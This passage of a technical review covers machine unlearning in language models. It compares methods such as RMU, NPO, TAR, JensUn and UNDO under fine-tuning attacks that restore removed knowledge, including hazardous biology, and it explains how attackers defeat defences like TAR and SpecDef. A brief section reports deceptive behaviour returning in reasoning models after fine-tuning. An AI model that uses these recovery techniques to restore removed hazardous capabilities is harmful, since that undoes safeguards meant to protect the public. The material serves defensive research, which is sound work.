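Yang and colleagues tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every model started at zero. Random guessing alone would raise a model's score to 33 percent. Gradient difference's scores of 48.1 and 54.8 percent are therefore evidence of recovered knowledge, but its score after fine-tuning on Alpaca is not. SSIUU improves clearly on gradient difference but only slightly on ordinary NPO.

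On TOFU, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts partly restored the model's answers, measured by their overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap rose from 19.3 to 45.4 after unlearning with gradient difference, and from 17.8 to 31.8 after unlearning with SSIUU, which prevents suppression. Preventing suppression therefore reduced the return of the facts by about half but did not stop it.

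The toy model suggests a possible reason for this. Let $g=p-n$, where $p$ promotes every answer and $n$ suppresses it. Unlearning can reach $g=0.1$ by raising $n$ from 0 to 0.9 or by lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.1. In either case, fine-tuning on $a$ restores the output for $b$ to 0.86. Recovery in this model therefore depends on whether the facts share the factor, regardless of whether the edit adds suppression or removes support.

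### A formula for recovery in knowledge graphs

Fazel and colleagues were able to write down how further training restores a deleted fact because knowledge-graph embeddings have a simple structure. The score of a fact such as "Lima, located in, South America" depends on three lists of numbers, one for each place and one for the relation. To delete the fact, an unlearning method moves the numbers for Lima and South America, which also disturbs other facts about them, such as Lima being the capital of Peru. Later training on those other facts repairs them by moving the numbers back, which also restores the deleted fact. The researchers found that the numbers for the relation contributed little to its return.

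To calculate this effect, they use the tangent kernel, which describes how strongly a training step on one fact changes the score of another. Let each row of $\Phi$ be the gradient of one training fact's score, and let $r$ list how far unlearning has worsened each of those scores. The later training then changes the weights by approximately

$$\Delta\theta=-\Phi^{\top}(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\sigma I)^{-1}r$$

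where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma$ is smaller for longer training. In a simplified version, the training leaves a fraction

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda+\sigma}$$

of the original edit along each direction, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly that direction affects the training facts. With $\sigma=1$, an edit keeps 1 percent of its size where $\lambda=99$, half where $\lambda=1$ and all of it where $\lambda=0$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the formula gives the earlier result for the linear network, in which training on $a$ removed all the displacement along $a$ and nothing else.

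The method based on this, kernel-anticipated unlearning, predicts at every step how later training will change the scores. For each fact to forget, it takes the current or predicted score, whichever makes the fact look more plausible, and changes the embeddings to reduce that plausibility. Because the later training data is unknown, the method uses retained facts and plausible invented ones in its place. On FB15k-237, it reduced leakage by 46 to 63 percent compared with the better of two existing methods, depending on the type of embedding. On CoDEx-L, a graph with 77,951 entities, the reduction was 50 to 82 percent. It also ranked the retained facts better than the existing methods.

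Fazel and colleagues then replaced only the forgetting loss in their procedure with losses based on rival explanations. At similar levels of initial forgetting on FB15k-237, a plain loss leaked 0.0250, a loss that avoided the directions used by retained facts leaked 0.0158, the best rival loss leaked 0.0150, and their own loss leaked 0.0111. Weight distance regularization and connectivity-based fine-tuning also leaked less than the plain loss, but weight distortion did not, although it was one of the most resistant methods in the image experiments.

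The formula is approximate because it treats the gradients as fixed and assumes plain gradient descent, while the real training used the Adam optimizer. The researchers therefore use it to predict which facts will recover most, not how much each will recover.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

| Explanation | Edits that fine-tuning is likely to reverse | Main tests of the method based on it |
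|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Those that stay close to the original weights | Image classifiers |
| Forget-retain alignment gap | Those that change weights used by retained text | Language models with 1 to 14 billion weights |
| Minor components | Those along the directions in which activations vary most | Language models with 8 to 9 billion weights |
| Spurious unlearning neurons | Those that add suppression | Language models with 3 billion weights |
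| Tangent kernel | Those along directions that affect later training data | Knowledge-graph embeddings |

Apart from the one based on distance, these explanations have much in common. Later training easily changes the parts of a model that many texts use, so edits to those parts do not last. The formulas for minor components and knowledge graphs are especially similar, because in both, training reverses an edit quickly along strong directions and slowly along weak ones. Suppressing neurons could be one way of editing these shared parts.

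The explanations differ on what happens when the attacker trains for longer. In the formula for minor components, every direction with some variance eventually recovers. In the knowledge-graph formula, training never affects some directions because no training fact depends on them. The alignment gap relies on similar unaffected weights, but Fazel and colleagues point out that a knowledge graph has no such weights, since forgotten facts share all their entities with retained ones. Language models may be closer to one case or the other depending on the subject, since invented authors have few ties to other knowledge while hazardous biology has many to ordinary biology.

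How much knowledge returns also depends on the attacker's data. After unlearning with RMU, the 3-billion-weight model in *Distance Is Not Enough* had an extraction strength of 0.054. Fine-tuning on retained data raised it to 0.123, while fine-tuning on retained and forgotten data together raised it to 0.755. The distance and the alignment gap each give this model a single score, so neither can describe its resistance to both attacks. Only the knowledge-graph formula takes the attacker's data as an input.

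It is also unclear whether a small, well-targeted edit can resist relearning. The alignment gap implies that it can, but weight distance implies the opposite. The pruning experiments do not settle this, because every pruned TOFU model was much farther from the original than any model unlearned by an ordinary method. A fair test would make edits of equal size and equal initial forgetting to the same language model, some in weights the model uses for retained text and some in weights it does not, and compare them under attacks of increasing length.

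## How ordinary unlearning methods compare

Standard unlearning methods were designed to lower a model's scores on forgotten material while preserving its other abilities, not to withstand further training. It is hard to compare how well they withstand it because studies use different methods, models and attacks.

### Eight methods under the same attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight methods to one model, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion weights. Every method used 1,600 texts from WMDP's forget set for biology and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia as the retain set. Five of the methods were gradient difference, RMU, circuit breaking, RepNoise and TAR, the last two of which developers had built to resist fine-tuning. The other three were:

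- RMU with latent adversarial training (RMU+LAT), which disturbs the model's activations on forgotten text during unlearning, so that the unlearning has to work in spite of the disturbance.
- Erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate someone who knows nothing about the subject.
- PullBack & proJect (PB&J), which removes directions from the activations, choosing those that matter most for the forget set and least for other text.

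The researchers saved eight checkpoints for each method and gave each an unlearning score. With $W$ for accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, $G$ for general performance, and the subscripts 0 and $u$ for the original and unlearned models, the score is

$$\frac{(W_0-W_u)-(G_0-G_u)}{W_0-0.25}$$

A score of 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing and general performance did not drop. RMU lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general performance by 0.06, which gives $(0.44-0.06)/0.45$, or 0.84.

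Every checkpoint was then tested with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which changed the model's activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each method's best-scoring checkpoint on the biology questions, before and after the most effective attack of each kind.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before | After prompt attack | After tampering |
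|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |

The unlearning score predicted resistance poorly. ELM had the lowest accuracy before the attacks and the highest after them. Circuit breaking had the best unlearning score, and prompt attacks recovered only two points, but tampering reversed about 90 percent of its effect. TAR was the most resistant, but Che and colleagues consider this unremarkable because its model could hardly write fluent text.

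With 1,273 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. RMU's lead over the next methods is too large to be explained by the random choice of questions, but the five methods between 64 and 67 percent are effectively tied. Each method also had only one training run, and a second run might have changed the order.

### Sixteen steps, or one

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo the unlearning within 16 steps, but only five of their nine fine-tuning attacks were that short. Those five used 64 texts, while the other four used 400 texts and between 25 and 50 steps. The most effective attack on a method may have been one of the longer ones, so 50 steps is the safer figure for the accuracies in the table.

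Their shortest attack was a single gradient step on 64 general biology papers, cut to 512 tokens each, and it raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The study didn't include a model that had never been trained on the unlearned material, but one step on general biology could hardly teach a model the answers to over 300 questions. The models are also unlikely to have improved just by choosing the longest option, because that strategy scores 46 percent and most of them must have ended above 50. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data gained nothing from fine-tuning on unrelated text.

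Prompt attacks revealed much less of the models' remaining knowledge than fine-tuning did. For 64 of the 65 models tested, including an extra TAR model that its developers had released, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also took less compute, since gradient-based searches for adversarial prompts needed thousands of passes through the model.

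### Changing the optimizer

An unlearning method's resistance also depends on the optimizer. *Spectral Unlearning* keeps three familiar losses (gradient difference, NPO and RMU) and changes how their gradients alter the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the step for each weight separately. Without its running averages, it moves every weight in a matrix by the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient $G$:

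$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G)$$

A spectral update treats the matrix as a whole. The singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^\top$ splits the gradient into separate directions and lists their strengths in $\Sigma$. The update drops the strengths and moves equally far along every direction:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$$

Suppose that

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

This gradient has strength 4 along $(1,1)$ and strength 2 along $(1,-1)$. All its entries are positive, so the first rule subtracts $\eta$ from every weight. That changes the output for the input $(1,1)$ but leaves the output for $(1,-1)$ unchanged. For the spectral update, $UV^\top$ is the identity matrix, so the update changes both outputs equally.

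The relearning test fine-tuned an unlearned model on a random 40 of the 400 TOFU question-answer pairs it had been trained to forget. A model trained only on the retain set learned little about the other 360 pairs from these 40. With all three losses, extraction strength after relearning was lower when SOAP, a practical approximation of the spectral update, had replaced AdamW. RMU rebounded more sharply with AdamW. NPO ended lowest with either optimizer, and with SOAP it stayed close to the model trained only on the retain set.

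In the main TOFU results with AdamW, RMU initially forgot more than NPO, so initial forgetting does not explain NPO's lead. RMU's forgetting score was 0.68 in a model with 1 billion weights and 0.79 in one with 3 billion, while NPO's was 0.66 in both.

*Spectral Unlearning* attributes SOAP's advantage with RMU to larger changes in the activations on forgotten text, which may take more fine-tuning to undo. The advantage also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that relearning first reverses changes along the dominant directions, since spectral updates put more of the change in other directions. But the best learning rate for RMU was two to three times as high with SOAP as with AdamW. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between the two optimizers, so comparing models at equal distance from the original weights would help show whether the direction of the weight change matters or only its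 size.

### Strong against prompts, weak against fine-tuning

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, designed a method for forgetting without wrecking the model. For each forgotten token, it minimises

$$\max\left(0,\;0.7\log V-H(p)\right)$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the loss reaches zero when the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among about 3,800 equally likely tokens. After that the token no longer affects the weights. Before each forgetting step, the method takes three steps on retained data to repair any damage, and it trains only LoRA matrices.

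Each model's score on TOFU was the harmonic mean of three quantities: general usefulness, one minus the probability of the forgotten answers, and one minus the overlap with those answers. Over two model sizes and three forget sets, BLADE averaged 0.82. Its strongest rival, PDU, which also limits how much retained knowledge the model may lose, averaged 0.78. After unlearning with BLADE, two jailbreak prompts recovered fewer than 3 percent of the forgotten answers from the smaller model.

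The researchers then fine-tuned the models for one pass through the forget set. On average, BLADE's score fell by 69 percent, from 0.82 to roughly 0.25, and PDU's fell by 61 percent, from 0.78 to roughly 0.3. For comparison, SimNPO, a variant of NPO that had hardly made the smaller model forget anything, scored about 0.25 without any attack.

This relearning set contained every tested answer, so without a never-trained model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from new learning. The experiment also used a single random seed, so the difference between BLADE and PDU is weak evidence that either resists relearning better. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that BLADE moves the weights only just far enough to hide the forgotten text. This is plausible because BLADE's loss stops penalizing the output once it is uncertain enough.

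### Rankings across studies

This table lists the methods in each study from least to most recovery, leaving out those that developers built to resist fine-tuning.

| Study | Relearning set | Budget | Least to most recovery | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Biology papers or Wikipedia text | 1 to 50 steps | RMU (57% accuracy), four methods (64–67%), ELM (71%) | No |
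| Łucki and colleagues | General biology papers | 10 texts, 30 updates | NPO (66% of the lost accuracy), DPO (80%), RMU (92%) | No |
| *Spectral Unlearning* | Forgotten TOFU pairs | 40 of 400 pairs | NPO, then RMU and gradient difference | Yes |
| *Distance Is Not Enough* | Forgotten and retained TOFU pairs | One pass | NPO (extraction strength up 0.20), RMU (up 0.70) | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Forgotten facts about celebrities | 30% of the facts | NPO (19% accuracy), gradient difference (55%) | No |
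| Deeb and Roger | Random birthdays | 628 facts, six passes | Gradient difference (recovery rate under 35%), RMU (high) | Yes |
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | Whole TOFU forget set | One pass, 40 to 400 pairs | PDU (score down 61%), BLADE (down 69%) | No |

RMU ranks first in one study and last in three others, partly because Che and colleagues did not test NPO, which beats RMU elsewhere. The results for RMU and gradient difference still conflict, since RMU resisted relearning better on biology and gradient difference did better on birthdays.

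### Why the rankings disagree

Unlearning methods often produce very different levels of forgetting before relearning begins. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran several methods with the default settings of one software package. When the smaller model was made to forget 400 TOFU pairs, the average probability of a forgotten answer was 0.05 after gradient difference, 0.11 after RMU, 0.21 after NPO and 0.84 after SimNPO. Ranking the methods by final score would partly reflect these differences. Overly strong unlearning also distorts the ranking. In Che and colleagues' experiment, gradient difference had ruined the model's writing, so some of the model's large recovery may be repair of general ability. Gradient difference's success with birthdays is probably partly because the model learned them in a late round of fine-tuning.

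Unlearning may also be easier to undo when a method adds LoRA matrices instead of changing the model's own weights, as Hu and colleagues suspect. Che and colleagues used LoRA for gradient difference, ELM and circuit breaking, and models unlearned with these three methods recovered the most knowledge. But the methods differ in many other ways, and recovery after circuit breaking was only one point higher than after RepNoise, which changes all the weights. The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of fine-tuning used in the attack. Across the 65 models, the success of LoRA attacks predicted the success of full fine-tuning attacks less well than the success of prompt attacks predicted the success of attacks on the activations.

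The question format changes what counts as recovery. Che and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, as did Łucki and colleagues, while the TOFU studies measured how much of an answer the model could write. Hu and colleagues found written answers harder to restore after RMU. NPO's lower score in Łucki and colleagues' experiment may partly reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format, since they had also used multiple-choice questions in the NPO unlearning.

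RMU also varies with the layer it targets. Its objective depends only on the activations at that layer, so the gradient reaches only the weights up to that point. The later layers keep whatever they store, and fine-tuning only has to restore the signal they receive. Che and colleagues trained layers 5 to 7 of a model with 32 layers. *Spectral Unlearning* targets the seventh layer in both of its models, the smaller of which has 16 layers. RMU therefore leaves over three quarters of the layers untouched in the first study, but little more than half in the smaller model of the second. Running RMU at several layers of a single model, under the same attack, would show how much the choice of layer contributes.

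### What can be ranked, and how long each method held

The best-supported ranking is that models unlearned with NPO recover less knowledge in short attacks than those unlearned with RMU or gradient difference. The table of rankings shows this result against RMU in three studies and against gradient difference in two, with different models and data. NPO may only slow recovery, because Łucki and colleagues completely restored the knowledge it had removed by fine-tuning on 1,000 general biology papers. Fine-tuning on Hu and colleagues' background text also reversed NPO, gradient difference and gradient ascent by about the same amount.

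There is not enough evidence to rank RMU against gradient difference, BLADE against PDU, or the methods that Che and colleagues measured at 64 to 67 percent against one another. For each method, the next table gives the longest attack it withstood in these comparisons and a short attack that reversed most of the unlearning.

| Method | Withstood | Failed against |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 40 forgotten TOFU pairs, when SOAP had done the unlearning | 10 general biology papers, 30 updates |
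| Gradient difference | 628 random birthdays, six passes | Biology papers, at most 50 steps |
| RMU | None | 5 forgotten texts, 15 updates |
| Circuit breaking, ELM, PB&J, RMU+LAT | None | Biology papers, at most 50 steps |
| BLADE, PDU | None | One pass through the forget set, answers included |

Both successes in the middle column involve facts that the models learned by fine-tuning. For hazardous biology, which the models learned in their main training, the 50-step limit allows more steps than an attack needs, since a single step restored more than 25 points for most of the methods.

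## Unlearning methods built to resist relearning

A few dozen steps of fine-tuning can reverse ordinary unlearning, so researchers have designed methods to resist it. Some train the model against a simulated attacker, and others try to leave the model in a state that later training hardly changes. Methods that need more compute retrain the model from partly or wholly random weights, or control during pretraining where the model stores the unwanted knowledge.

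### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR starts from a model that has already unlearned a subject and repeatedly attacks it during further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes an objective with two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the weights $\theta$ for $J$ steps on the attacker's loss $L_a$:

$$\theta^{(0)}=\theta,\qquad \theta^{(j+1)}=\theta^{(j)}-\eta\nabla L_a(\theta^{(j)})$$

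At the outer level, the developer looks for weights that still lack the knowledge after the attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\theta^{(J)})\right]+\lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy does badly on the forget set. The retain term combines the ordinary loss on the retain set with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that set. Calculating exactly how $\theta$ affects the result of a long attack would take a lot of compute, so TAR takes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights.

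The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ makes a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss fell again later. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead eventually blocked the simulated attacks throughout.

Training took 750 outer steps against attacks of 64 steps each. Even one attack per outer step would require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, which the researchers reduced with a shortcut for sampling attacks. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP, averaged over up to 26 attacks, and on the MMLU subjects that the model should keep.

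| Subject | Original model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Other subjects, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Adding this resistance lowered scores on the other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which cites the retest by Qi and colleagues and claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of 5,000.

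### Why an unsimulated attack can succeed

A made-up example with one weight shows how a model can resist every simulated attack and still be easy to retrain. Let $x$ be the weight's signed distance from the value that restores a fact, and let the attacker's loss be $\tfrac{h}{2}x^2$. Each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta h$. A developer who simulates only attacks with a learning rate of 0.1 can defeat them by making the loss so steep that $h=20$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by −1, so the weight moves back and forth without getting closer to the value that restores the fact. An attacker who uses a learning rate of 0.05 instead restores the fact in one step, because $1-\eta h$ is then zero.

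An attacker with a learning rate of 0.05 reaches the bottom in one step, and one with a rate of 0.01 covers about 99 percent of the distance in 20 steps. The fact was easy to restore, but the developer had tested only one learning rate, and the attack fails at that rate.

Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR is consistent with this, since it succeeded once they raised the learning rate more gradually. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance also varies under some learning rates they had not simulated. They show that a developer can patch such weaknesses by adding the successful attacks to training. That helps before release, but an attacker who already has the weights can keep looking for settings the developer never simulated.

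A defence can also fail when the attacker uses more data. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) adds an attack-aware term when unlearning deceptive behaviour in two reasoning models, QwQ and R1. After fine-tuning on ten pairs of examples meant to restore the behaviour, QwQ was deceptive on only about 4 percent of held-out items, but after 25 pairs the rate was 83 to 86 percent. R1's rate after 25 pairs was about 24 percent, roughly half what it was without the term.

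When the developers merged the LoRA matrices into the model's own weights before the attack, a version without hardening also stayed near 3 percent after ten pairs, though it too had reverted by 25. A test with only ten pairs could not have distinguished it from the hardened version.

MUDMAN, which Sondej, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also unlearns against a simulated attacker but is designed to do less damage. It changes a weight only if the gradients for unlearning and for retaining other knowledge have the same sign. If the two gradients are $(3,-2)$ and $(1,1)$, for example, it updates the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. It also normalises the unlearning gradients to keep their size from varying widely during training. Its developers report a 40 percent improvement over TAR. Two of them, Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, later developed the gradient filter that accounted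 for most of the resistance in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated fine-tuning with a simpler opponent that can move the weights a distance $\rho$ in any direction. If $F$ is an unlearning objective such as NPO, which is low when the model has forgotten, their method solves

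$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} F(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

For a small $\rho$, the most harmful move is approximately $\delta=\rho\,\nabla F/\lVert\nabla F\rVert$. Each forgetting step therefore needs two gradients, one to find this move and one to unlearn at the shifted weights. The method is called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) because it favours flat regions. For example, a move of 0.1 from the unlearned weights raises $F$ by 0.5 if $F$ rises as $50x^2$, but by only 0.005 if it rises as $0.5x^2$.

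Unlike TAR, SAM does not depend on particular attack settings, because this opponent can move the weights in any direction. But SAM protects only against moves up to $\rho$, and an attacker can move the weights farther by training longer.

Other researchers have found little benefit from SAM. Xiao and colleagues report that it reduced recovery slightly in some settings but not in others, and that it often hurt general performance. Singh and colleagues combined it with NPO on their historical facts. The model still answered 15 percent of the questions it was meant to forget after unlearning, and 58 percent after fine-tuning. They report that they could not get the method to work on this data despite a small search over settings, so their result is better evidence of how hard SAM is to tune than of how well it resists relearning when it works.

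### Reducing the effect of later fine-tuning

Invariant unlearning, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant for customers who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes. In simplified form, it adds a penalty on the gradients of ordinary fine-tuning tasks, with losses $\ell_i$, to the unlearning loss $L_u$:

$$\min_\theta\ L_u(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\rVert^2$$

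If these gradients are small at the unlearned weights, the first steps of such fine-tuning hardly change the model. Wang and colleagues report that including a single harmless data set in the unlearning also protected the model against fine-tuning on other tasks, such as mathematics and sentiment analysis. On WMDP, the resulting model resisted this fine-tuning better than models unlearned with ordinary NPO or RMU.

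The penalty shrinks the gradient only at the start of fine-tuning and only for the tasks the developer chose. An attacker who has some of the forgotten data trains on a different loss, whose gradient may still be large. Withstanding fine-tuning by ordinary customers therefore doesn't show that a model can withstand a direct attack, as *Distance Is Not Enough* demonstrated with the RMU model. Shrinking the gradient may also be less effective than it looks, because optimizers such as Adam largely cancel out differences in gradient size.

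Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, take the opposite approach and make the loss so steep that training fails. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the 25 largest singular values of each weight matrix in a few layers by a factor $\alpha$. It then inserts an extra layer that undoes the multiplication, so the model's outputs stay the same.

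This is an extreme version of the earlier rescaling of two weights, $q$ and $k$, whose product determines the output. If the product should equal 1 and the loss is $(qk-1)^2$, the curvature in the direction of $k$ is $2q^2$. With $q=k=1$, the curvature is 2. With $q=100$ and $k=0.01$, it is 20,000, and gradient descent on $k$ diverges and breaks the model at any learning rate above 0.0001. An attacker who stays at that rate makes almost no progress, because a weight elsewhere in the model with an ordinary curvature of 2 keeps 98 percent of its error after 100 steps.

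Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of a Llama 3.1 model that had unlearned biology with ELM. With a factor of $\alpha=10{,}000$, every attack at each of five learning rates broke the model, and its biology score stayed near 20 percent. SpecDef hardly changed the model's general performance before the attacks. Too small a factor can help the attacker. In a model with 20 billion weights, $\alpha=1{,}000$ cut the steps an attack needed at one learning rate from 580 to 16, although at least one of those runs badly damaged the model's general predictions.

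SpecDef removes no knowledge and is easy to undo. An attacker who finds the extra layers can multiply each one back into its neighbour, just as $q$ and $k$ become a single weight with curvature 2. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a broader limit. If such a defence has raised the largest singular value in $n$ layers to $M$, an attacker can lower it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers. For $M=10{,}000$, adding three layers for each original one lowers it to 10. They therefore recommend such methods against accidental misuse but not against a skilled attacker. SpecDef is also designed to slow all fine-tuning, including the kind a customer wants.

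The defence BECON also aims to slow harmful fine-tuning, and it did better than RepNoise on two of three seeds in an earlier comparison. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* combines BECON with NPO to unlearn WMDP biology in Zephyr-7B. After fine-tuning on 60 forgotten samples, the model with BECON answered 36 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 63 percent for NPO alone. The original Zephyr model scored about the same as NPO alone did after the attack, so the attack undid ordinary NPO.

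### A bounded loss with a fixed reply

JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, does not simulate an attack. It trains the model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea" and measures the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

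where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same measure keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, it can never exceed $\log 2$, so longer training does not push the model ever further from sensible text.

It also starts gently. If $q$ is the probability the model gives to the next word of the refusal, Singh and colleagues show that the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is

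$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for the KL divergence},\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for the JSD}$$

Before unlearning, the model almost never begins an answer with "No idea". With $q=0.001$, the first expression is about 2 and the second about 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient at the start because the model matches the original. With the KL divergence, the forget loss therefore makes large changes before the retain loss can counteract them, and the model does not recover from the early damage.

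After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 600 steps on either 200 general-knowledge questions or the 400 questions in the retain set. The retain set covers events similar to the forgotten ones, such as other space missions and volcanic eruptions. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that each model answered correctly in at least one wording.

| Method | Unlearning steps | Before fine-tuning | After general knowledge | After the retain set |
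|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL divergence | 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

JensUn's resistance to relearning from the retain set depended on longer unlearning, since after 200 steps it did no better than RMU. Doubling the length of unlearning hardly helped the other methods. The RMU model regained only 2 points after fine-tuning on general knowledge, so its main weakness in that test was that it hadn't fully forgotten the material before fine-tuning.

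The shape of the loss may not fully explain the striking contrast with the KL divergence. JensUn also used a learning rate more than three times as high, which its gentler loss made possible, so it may have changed the weights more. Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers resist relearning better when unlearning changes their weights more. Measuring how far each model's weights moved would help separate the two explanations.

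JensUn only slightly reduced the model's other abilities. Accuracy fell from 60.1 to 56.0 percent on questions about neighbouring events and from 59.6 to 57.7 percent on MMLU. A judge rated the unlearned model's general answers almost as good as the original's. The unlearned model refused or produced broken text on about 4 percent of retained questions, rising to 9 percent for subjects close to the Cod Wars. One run takes about 15 minutes on two graphics cards.

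### Copying the wanted behaviour into a reset model

Fine-tuning can revive knowledge that unlearning left in the weights, so a more drastic remedy is to discard the weights and keep only the behaviour. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, UNDO, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. It works in three steps:

1. Unlearn the original model with an ordinary method, so that its outputs no longer show the knowledge.
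2. Make a copy and mix its weights with random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

With $\theta_u$ for the unlearned weights and $N$ for random weights like those at the start of training, the second step is

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

where $\beta$ scales the noise. When $\alpha=0$, the copy keeps all its weights, including whatever hidden knowledge they contain. When $\alpha=1$, nothing of the old weights remains and the copy has to relearn everything it should be able to do. The values in between trade computing power for resistance, because more noise destroys more hidden knowledge but makes the distillation longer.

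On the small models trained to forget Korean or arithmetic, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. This is a stronger result than showing only that relearning is slow, because the retrained model had never learned the skill. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires a label for every document.

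Even with this saving, the method takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning. If the same share applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, resetting one would take as much compute as training on 330 to 440 billion tokens, while JensUn needs a few hundred steps. The extra compute may be acceptable for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one for release, since the smaller model starts from random weights anyway.

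The method also depends on the first step, because if the unlearned model's predictions still contain some of the knowledge, the copy can learn it from them. Lee and colleagues report better resistance on WMDP too, but hazardous biology is a harder case than a separate language or arithmetic because it overlaps with much that a model should keep.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a way for developers to choose during pretraining where a model stores a subject. They reserve some weights for the subject and mask the gradients so that text labelled as belonging to it updates only those weights. Other text trains the model in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, but could also keep a copy with those weights intact for trusted users.

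The method can tolerate missing labels better than filtering can. Suppose a model's output for a fact is $r+s$, where $r$ is a reserved weight, $s$ is an ordinary one, and the correct output is 1. Both start at zero. Labelled examples of the fact change only $r$, and unlabelled ones change both equally. If 90 percent of the examples have labels and the two kinds are evenly mixed, $s$ moves a tenth as far as $r$, and training ends with $r \approx 0.91$ and $s \approx 0.09$. Deleting $r$ leaves only about 9 percent of the fact. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the model could still learn the whole fact from the remaining tenth with enough training.

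*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking, using it to remove one language from a model trained on synthetic bilingual data and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method kept more of the wanted knowledge than filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing did for the same amount of forgetting. Fine-tuning the biology model back to the baseline's performance took seven times as many steps as fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU.

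RMU is one of the easiest methods to reverse, so a factor of seven over it is hard to interpret alone. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model, depending on the filter. Selective gradient masking's factor of seven falls within that range, though the two studies used different models and subjects.

These methods cannot help with a model that already exists, or with a deletion request that arrives after training. The developer must also choose which subjects to target before knowing how the model will turn out, which is realistic for hazardous biology but not for one person's private data.

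### How long each approach held

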